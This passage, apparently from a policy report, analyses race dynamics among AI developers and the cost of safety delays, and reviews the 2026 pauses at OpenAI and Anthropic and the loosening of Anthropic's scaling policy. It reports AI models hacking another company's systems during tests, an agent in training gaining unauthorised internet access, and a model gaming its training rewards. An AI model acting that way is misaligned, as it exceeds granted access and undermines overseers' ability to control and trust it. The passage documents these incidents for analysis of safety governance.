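(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α

Pacing here means keeping level with the safety threshold. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. These ranges closely match those of the two-developer game, although here they come from profits over time rather than from a single prize.

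In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so both equilibria exist. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races, it could slow to the safe pace until the rival catches up and then race again. It would earn about 1.5 per cent less this way than by racing from the start. That small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race, even though both firms would earn more if they both kept to the safe pace.

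The formulas suggest two ways to make restraint easier. One is to keep a rival's progress from hurting a firm's profits, which would eliminate the gap between the cutoffs, (1 − *g*)β. The other is faster safety research, which can reduce the pressure to race as well as make each model safer. If *g* rose from one half to three quarters, both cutoffs would halve, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would then be high enough to rule out unconditional racing.

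Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Developers often use their best models internally for some time before releasing them, so rivals learn about a breakthrough late. In the model, a longer delay lets a firm that speeds up build a larger lead before the other can respond. At intermediate hazards, pacing lasts only if the delay is below a certain limit, although a high enough hazard sustains it at any delay. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information, but their teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice, whereas the firms in this model can punish a rival that speeds up.

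*Racing to Ruin* supposes instead that a firm that stops can never resume. If both firms see each other's decisions immediately and know that the other is rational, they stop, although competition may carry them further than a monopolist would go. But if each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops, and trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster with certainty. Faster detection can also backfire at intermediate levels of trust. A firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

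These results assume rational firms that agree on how dangerous the technology is. Real developers disagree about this, and the models provide no way to measure which range the industry is in. The models also leave out public losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about these losses would find pacing easier than firms that cared only about profits.

### How large is the effect?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how market structure affects the tax. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread among more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to have negative value for them, because, as in the two-developer game when *L* is 500, a company that drops out is still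 exposed to a disaster caused by another.

Giving developers more money or computing power always brings AGI forward, but its effect on safety depends on the size of the market. Extra resources increase the risk in a market above the critical size, but below it they can make the result safer, because a firm that values the prize uses some of them to protect it. A limit on computing power that reduces risk in a crowded industry could therefore increase it in a concentrated one.

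Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of these effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, three developers go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate.

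Gan then asks how much safety one more month of delay must buy before a developer accepts it. He measures this in cumulative hazard, *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ (here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). For *N* racing developers, the minimum is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half, the minimum is about 8.3 per cent a month. Simple impatience accounts for 0.25 points of that. Another 0.5 arises because each developer bears only a third of the danger it adds, and the contest for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5.

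If a common rule set the same research share for every developer, impatience would be their only reason to hurry, so a month of delay would be worthwhile if it brought a gain of just 0.25 per cent. The developers would then take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent. They would jointly benefit from a delay of more than four years that none of them would accept alone. Even if the rule could delay them by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 47 per cent.

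The share of this difference that Gan attributes to the contest depends on the order of his calculation. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each developer count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. When he starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest's share is 69 per cent in the first order and 20 per cent in the second, with an average of 44 per cent.

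Gan did not measure how strongly the market rewards an early arrival. He assumed that racing developers spend half their computing on research and chose the value of κ that would make them do so. Assuming a different share would give a different κ, and if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the half share. His model also leaves out customer revenue, so it cannot show whether buyers would reward safety. The calibration is best read as showing that competition could plausibly outweigh impatience by a wide margin, not as an estimate of how long real companies would wait.

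When one developer in the model cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop only 27 per cent as large as the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about unilateral restraint. According to an account of their work by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a credible commitment by one firm to move more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up in response to a small act of restraint, and they speed up if the prize is small compared with what they would keep without it.

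Gan also considers a case where every developer must devote 25 per cent of its computing to safety instead of 5. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, but the developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing, which leaves less for customers. If a common rule also limited their speed, the chance would be about 4 per cent. Competition can thus push a company to avoid one form of the safety tax, slowing down, even when it fully meets a requirement to devote computing to safety. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies voluntarily agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed.

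### A race in the laboratory

All of these models assume that people respond to incentives in a particular way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified race between two companies, each played by one participant. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs.

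In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each also earned 1 unit that round if both chose Safe, or 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the game ended, whoever was ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

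A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 90 per cent group, a player who won by choosing Unsafe in every round therefore had a one in ten chance of keeping their earnings.

Participants took the risk surprisingly often, choosing Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90 per cent group would be more careful than the 60 per cent group, but found practically no difference (0.03 of a standard deviation). They added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. It differed from each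 of the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

The opponent's previous move was a better predictor. In a regression that included both players' previous moves and their positions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe as after the opponent chose Safe. This roughly fits an assurance game, where each side's caution depends on the other's. However, the effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance.

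The finding in the title is weaker still. When both players had last chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step the player was behind (*p* = 0.048). Without adjusting for the player's first-round choice, the effect was somewhat smaller and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). When the player had last chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were behind were less likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Participants who were behind did choose Unsafe more often overall, but the experiment does not establish that falling behind caused it.

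The experiment also provides little evidence about how companies behave. The participants were anonymous individuals playing for a few pounds, with no board, investors or reputation to consider. A setback hurt only the winner, so nobody had to fear a disaster caused by somebody else, a risk that is central to the models of AI races. No participant ever worked without a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

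### When safety is profitable

Companies in many industries compete fiercely and still sell safe products. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give three reasons: customers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies compensate the people they injure, and regulators keep unsafe products off the market. If these forces worked as well for AI, a developer that skipped the safety tax would gain little. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought these forces might not be enough, and that developers might therefore have to cooperate. The two-developer game helps show how strong each force would have to be.

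If customers preferred the safer product enough that skipping the tax gave a developer a 55 per cent chance of winning instead of 80, both developers would pay it, as calculated above. Human evaluators preferred InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3, which is somewhat encouraging, but they were paid raters, not customers. Customers reward only the safety that they can see and that benefits them. A business will notice if a model invents figures or leaks its data, but it can't observe whether the model has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and most of the harm would fall on other people. A long delay is even harder to sell, because customers have no new product to prefer while they wait.

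Liability imposes a cost on the developer that causes a disaster. Suppose that *L* is zero, but a winner that causes a disaster must pay damages. Each developer will pay the safety tax when its rival does if the damages are above 275, and will pay it regardless if they are above 500. Both thresholds are much lower than the 1,250 needed when a disaster hurts both developers equally, because a developer can avoid damages by being careful but can't avoid the harm from a disaster its rival causes.

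However, a court cannot collect more than the company has. If the winner's remaining assets are worth 200, a bill for 500 deters no more than a bill for 200, which is too small to make either developer pay the tax. Compulsory insurance could raise the limit if insurers could estimate the risk and were willing to cover it. Victims would also have to prove which system caused the harm, and the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter developers from risking a disaster that would leave nobody able to sue.

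A regulator can penalise a developer for skipping the tax before anything goes wrong. Since that penalty does not depend on a disaster that happens only 10 per cent of the time, it can be much smaller:

| What skipping exposes a developer to | Needed if the rival pays | Needed if the rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| A loss that a disaster inflicts on both developers | 275 | 1,250 |
| Damages that only the developer at fault pays | 275 | 500 |
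| A certain penalty for skipping | 22 | 25 |

If the regulator caught only half of the developers that skipped the tax, a fine of 50 would have the same effect as a certain penalty of 25. This makes regulation look like the most practical of the three, but it depends on someone being able to tell whether a developer has paid the tax. An inspector can check whether a company has run a required test or waited a required number of months. Judging whether a safety case is sound takes more expertise, and companies have an incentive to present the cheapest version that would be accepted.

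Developers may want such a rule. In the game, if both would otherwise skip the tax, a penalty that makes both pay it raises each one's expected result from 45 − 0.1*L* to 50. Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies can support regulation of their own industry without being especially public-spirited, because a common constraint relieves them of the pressure to match their rivals' risks. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics with a less flattering explanation, that regulation could protect established companies and their profits from newcomers. A company's support for a rule is consistent with either motive, but the rule's content is better evidence, because a rule that slows its sponsor as much as everyone else does little to protect the sponsor's lead.

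Cooperation on safety research could also reduce the safety tax. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) presents a model in which shared investment in safety becomes more valuable as more developers take part, so joining can become the best choice even for a self-interested developer. This would work best for tools and findings that companies can share without helping each other build more capable models. Sharing would lower the cost of safety work for everyone, but a developer that still had to wait several months for results could fall behind rivals that did not wait.

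The same is true of a law that covers only some competitors. If a penalty forces one developer to pay the tax while a foreign rival skips it, the developer expects 20 − 0.08*L*. Unless *L* is above 1,250, the developer would do better with no law and both skipping the tax, so it has a financial reason to seek the law's repeal.

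## Have developers slowed down when it cost them something?

The models in the previous section suggest that a developer will seldom accept a delay while its rivals carry on. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each accepted such a delay several times, usually for a few weeks. Most of these pauses affected either pretraining or reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an AI model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

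| Developer and date | Trigger | Length | What stopped | What continued | Cost the developer stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | An attack by its models on another company, and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and evaluation | "Great cost and delays"; monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers |
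| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Unauthorised access to real systems by its models during tests | Several weeks for training environments | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training | No figure |
| Meta, reported 15 September | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Unauthorised internet access by an agent in training | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | No figure; it abandoned training of the model involved |
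| OpenAI, 28 September | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended when announced | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Training of frontier models, from 1 October | No figure |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | A higher internal standard, with no incident | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | Much of the lost time will not be recovered |

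Meta's delay is the hardest to weigh because, without knowing its length, nobody can compare it with Meta's position in the race. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had cited the delay while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

### Pauses that followed an incident

In July, OpenAI's models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored these workloads one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI held its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to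 its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

OpenAI did not say how much the lost time cost. It gave a figure only for its new monitoring system, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) that it covers. If that inference accounted for half of the company's computing, monitoring would add 10 per cent to the total. Unlike a pause, monitoring costs money for as long as it runs, though it may become cheaper, as Anthropic's classifiers did.

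Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations too. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks that models practise on. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still paused until they had a manual review or a better monitoring tool.

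These two measures set a developer back by different amounts. Evaluations do not make a model more capable, so pausing them slows a developer only if it needs the results before it can train or release something. While a training environment is paused, the model cannot learn from the tasks in it.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run gained access to the live internet it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped the run and then stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. This is a rarer sacrifice than a delay, because the company gives up much of the work it has already put into the model.

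The September pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, counted from the day of the incident. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, says the wider halt began hours after OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September. If so, most of the affected work stopped for only about six days.

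OpenAI seems to have used the time for safety work. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents attack its research environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Neither of its two pauses stopped all its research, and by OpenAI's count they took up 25 of the 72 days from 21 July, when it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, to 1 October.

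A pause after an incident is little evidence of what a developer would do if no incident had occurred. An incident can raise a company's estimate of the danger, which makes paying the tax more attractive, as in the two-developer game. A second incident could also bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so repairing a research environment with known weaknesses may be the cheapest option even for a company that cares only about profit.

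### Delays before any harm

OpenAI also slowed its work on Astra, a model that was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns.

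The slowdown was short. By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating, judged its new safeguards sufficient and announced that Astra would be available soon. OpenAI was also repairing its research environments during those weeks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the slowdown came from following its safety framework and how much from recovering from the incident.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version, had a clearer cause. OpenAI halted the rollout after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company that shelves a release loses sales, and perhaps some customers to a rival. But it can often keep using the model for its own research, so it may not lose its technical lead.

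OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended access to a model trained for long tasks after it behaved in unwanted ways during a limited internal trial. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these problems, so it added new tests and closer monitoring before restoring limited access.

Anthropic reports that it accepted several delays for the sake of safety before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview after finding signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to the environments it used for production training and spent about a month rebuilding the software behind them. Over 10 per cent of the environments had problems, and Anthropic reinstated those only after repairing them.

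The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

These measures were partly an investment in better products, because a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may be less useful to customers as well as less safe. They resemble the negative taxes that Leike described, except that the benefit came only after weeks of lost work.

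Anthropic's longest reported delay was to the general release of Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary highly critical of the company, cites an October post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. This delay was nearly three times as long as the one Anthropic announced in November. But a company can still use a model while holding back its release, which it can't do with a model whose pretraining it has postponed.

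### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision, nor any credible concern that one had occurred (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

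Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. The company may be giving up more than the money it spends on their salaries, because people who know how to train frontier models are scarce and cannot improve the next model while they are securing it.

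The company has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and reports fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Before using major algorithmic advances in training, it is assessing whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models. These assessments could cause further delay if an advance makes a model more capable but harder to supervise.

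Anthropic has also begun a trial of a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The wait is meant to restrain recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human involvement. During those two weeks, the developer loses the extra progress that the new model would have brought. If the new model would make research 10 per cent faster than the old one does, the developer loses the equivalent of 1.4 days of research at the old pace. If it would double the pace, the developer loses 14 days. This safety tax is therefore small while new models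 are only modestly better researchers than their predecessors, and it grows as self-improvement becomes a more serious concern.

The pretraining delay does not stop all capability research either. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report, cites a note by Amodei saying that smaller-scale work will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Starting pretraining six weeks late may therefore push back the finished model by less than six weeks, unless Anthropic extends the delay. The company has also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it improves its systems for detecting and preventing misuse.

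A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. This is probably the same delay. In the filing, Anthropic attributed it to work on preventing the theft of intellectual property and model weights (a model's parameters), while in the November announcement it also gave alignment as a reason.

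How much of the delay counts as a safety tax depends on whether the time went to security or alignment. Better security can prevent criminals or foreign governments from misusing a stolen model, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, so a business with no interest in public safety might have paid for some of it anyway. Time spent on alignment is stronger evidence of a safety tax, at least where the problem would not have bothered customers.

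### Weeks of delay against months of lead

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of the three-month lead in the earlier example, but only 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to twelve months. These figures assume that Anthropic has a lead and that its rivals do not slow down.

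When progress is faster, developers also give up more improvement with each week of delay. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay would give up about as much improvement as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

Even so, the delay is short compared with what stronger assurance might require. It is about 6 per cent of the two-year verification programme imagined earlier, and shorter than Greenblatt's minimum of two months for a leading company acting alone. The hold on Mythos exceeded that minimum but delayed only the release.

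Both companies continued to launch frontier models. OpenAI released Astra in September, and *Same Song, New Ticker* lists Anthropic's launches of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The November delay may still have hurt business, because pretraining comes at the start of a model's development. A company that postpones it can keep selling finished models and see the harm months later, when its next model is late.

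The pauses did not prevent rapid growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. That was a slowdown by the company's standards, but thezvi attributes it mainly to disappointing models and competition from Astra, and mentions a possible seasonal dip. The company also had about $131 billion in hand, so it could easily afford the salaries and extra computing.

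As a rough calculation, if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at 45 per cent a quarter and all of that growth came six weeks late, each later quarter would bring in about 16 per cent less than it otherwise would. For a quarter as large as the third quarter, that is about $2.6 billion. The loss could well be smaller, because existing models continue to sell and smaller-scale research recovers some time. It could also be larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, but the warning includes no estimate of the loss.

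### Would the delays have happened anyway?

*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to begin pretraining. Outsiders won't see the training start, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. They therefore can't rule out that the start would have been delayed anyway, for example by late chips or unfinished research.

The commentary nonetheless accepts that Anthropic delayed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This inference is reasonable, and the legal risk makes the disclosure to investors better evidence than the November essay. The disclosure is evidence that there was a delay of more than a month, but not that Anthropic would have trained the model in November if it had cared less about safety.

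The 14-day wait is even harder to check. Anthropic decides which research would improve capability and which is safety work, and the line between them is often unclear. For example, a tool that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as both. Amodei suggests that an independent evaluator could judge such cases, but *Same Song, New Ticker* found no sign in the essay that anyone outside Anthropic monitors the trial.

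Amodei's broader reply, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. The Mythos delay and the April freeze came before the incidents, so they support Amodei's claim more than the summer pauses do. But the evidence for the delay and the freeze comes mainly from Anthropic's own later accounts.

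Anthropic's filing also gives reason to expect only limited slowdowns from the company acting alone. On thezvi's reading, it will accept embedded evaluators (independent assessors with employee-like access) on its own, but regards the rest of "pacing the frontier" as something the whole industry must do. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own AI research. That position is compatible with a six-week delay and a two-week wait, but probably not with a delay long enough to make it lose the race.

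OpenAI has been more open about the chance of further interruptions, saying in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. It also promises to slow or stop development of any system that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a positive sign. She argued that pacing means taking as long as necessary to meet a reasonable safety standard. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that nothing guarantees developers will take that long, and that market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last.

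OpenAI's August pause fell short by Toner's test. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August after tightening its controls, and 23 days later an agent in a training run got past its restrictions on internet access. To its credit, OpenAI contained the incident and stopped far more work than the affected run. But the August pause was too short, or covered too few of the company's systems, to prevent another failure of the same general kind.

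Outside evaluators can check some of this work, with limits. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes by late October. METR also worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure the pace of development. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*.

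## Why do companies withdraw safety commitments, and what does withdrawal cost them?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise that could have required a pause, before it had led to one. As of November 2026, no published promise obliged the company to postpone its next training run. Outsiders can follow this case closely because Anthropic published each version of the policy and several of its employees argued about it with critics in public.

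### The promise of 2023

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first safety framework of its kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level required stricter security and testing than the one below. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 would cover any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own.

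Anthropic (2023) promised, in bold on the second page, to "pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back new ones, if its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. If a model tested close to the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

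The policy let Anthropic's board approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental. It could imagine a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added in a footnote that, to avoid a race to the bottom, it would not accept a catastrophic risk from its own models just because other companies' models posed one too.

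Anthropic presented the policy to the British government in similar terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting" and calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable of them.

### From exception to rule

Anthropic loosened the promise in stages. In the second version, from October 2024, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it did lower them, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the United States government to regulate.

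In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It activated the Level 3 safeguards the same month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

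Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such commitment.

| Version | If safeguards fall behind | If rivals carry on without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause training or delay release | May lower safeguards, while admitting the danger and pressing for regulation |
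| 3.0, February 2026 | Explain publicly why the benefits justify the risks | May carry on, unless Anthropic has a significant lead |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, if AI could significantly help moderately resourced groups with expert support to create new biological weapons, Anthropic would maintain protections at least as strong as those of Level 3 and apply them to more uses. The policy recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should be able to argue convincingly that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to misuse or steal their models. Meeting it would probably require security against state-backed attackers.

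Anthropic has replaced its pledge to pause with two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but says are "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of the company's models, including some used only internally, and explain why it is going ahead. If the explanation relies heavily on rivals posing the same danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. An outside review is required only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

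Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking only the precautions that its lead allows. The second is when all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether these conditions have been met.

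### Anthropic's reasons

The company's main argument is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic (2026) adds that two of its hopes for the original policy had failed. It had expected the danger thresholds to produce evidence that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial showed that the risk was high. Governments also moved more slowly than it had hoped. Anthropic also says that one company might be unable to achieve the security that the higher levels implied. It cites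 a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest standard is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, has given a fuller defence. Part of his argument is that employees can assess danger more candidly if the assessment has no automatic consequence. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have led to a pause of several years, which gave the company a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it.

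He also argues that a target motivates people only if they can reach it. To meet the Level 3 standard, many departments had to cooperate on classifiers that used computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate customers. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse without the policy. The higher security standards had no such effect, because he saw no way to meet them in the time available without pausing or nearly stopping.

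Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate, pausing alone would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. Some people would like a developer to do this as a warning to the world, but he thinks a company has more influence when it proposes a general halt while it is at the front of the race. He doesn't rule out a lone pause, but doubts that anybody can write down the right conditions for one in advance.

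This is a reasonable objection to an unconditional promise. If some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity, as Karnofsky believes, Anthropic's situation matches the right-hand column of the two-developer game, where paying the safety tax makes sense only if a disaster would badly harm the developer itself.

But the claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe needs more support. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint lowered the chance of catastrophe even though its rivals kept moving faster. For a pause to raise that chance, Anthropic would have to be much more careful than whoever overtook it, or its safety research would have to depend on staying at the frontier. Both may be true, but Anthropic has a strong interest in believing them, as does Karnofsky, who is married to the company's president.

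The change also leaves part of the honesty problem unsolved, because a company selling a model still has a reason not to report publicly that the model is extremely dangerous.

Williams and Freund point out that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. Amodei proposed legislation later that year, which partly answers this complaint, but the company had dropped the pledge months earlier.

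### Was the promise ever a constraint?

A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, since otherwise it could pause without having promised to. Critics therefore argue that if Anthropic was always going to drop its pledge once it became a burden, the pledge never constrained the company. Yudkowsky, who says he never had faith in the policy, claims that AI companies go back on safety promises that require sacrifice "as soon as the bill comes due". The only exception he could recall was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board.

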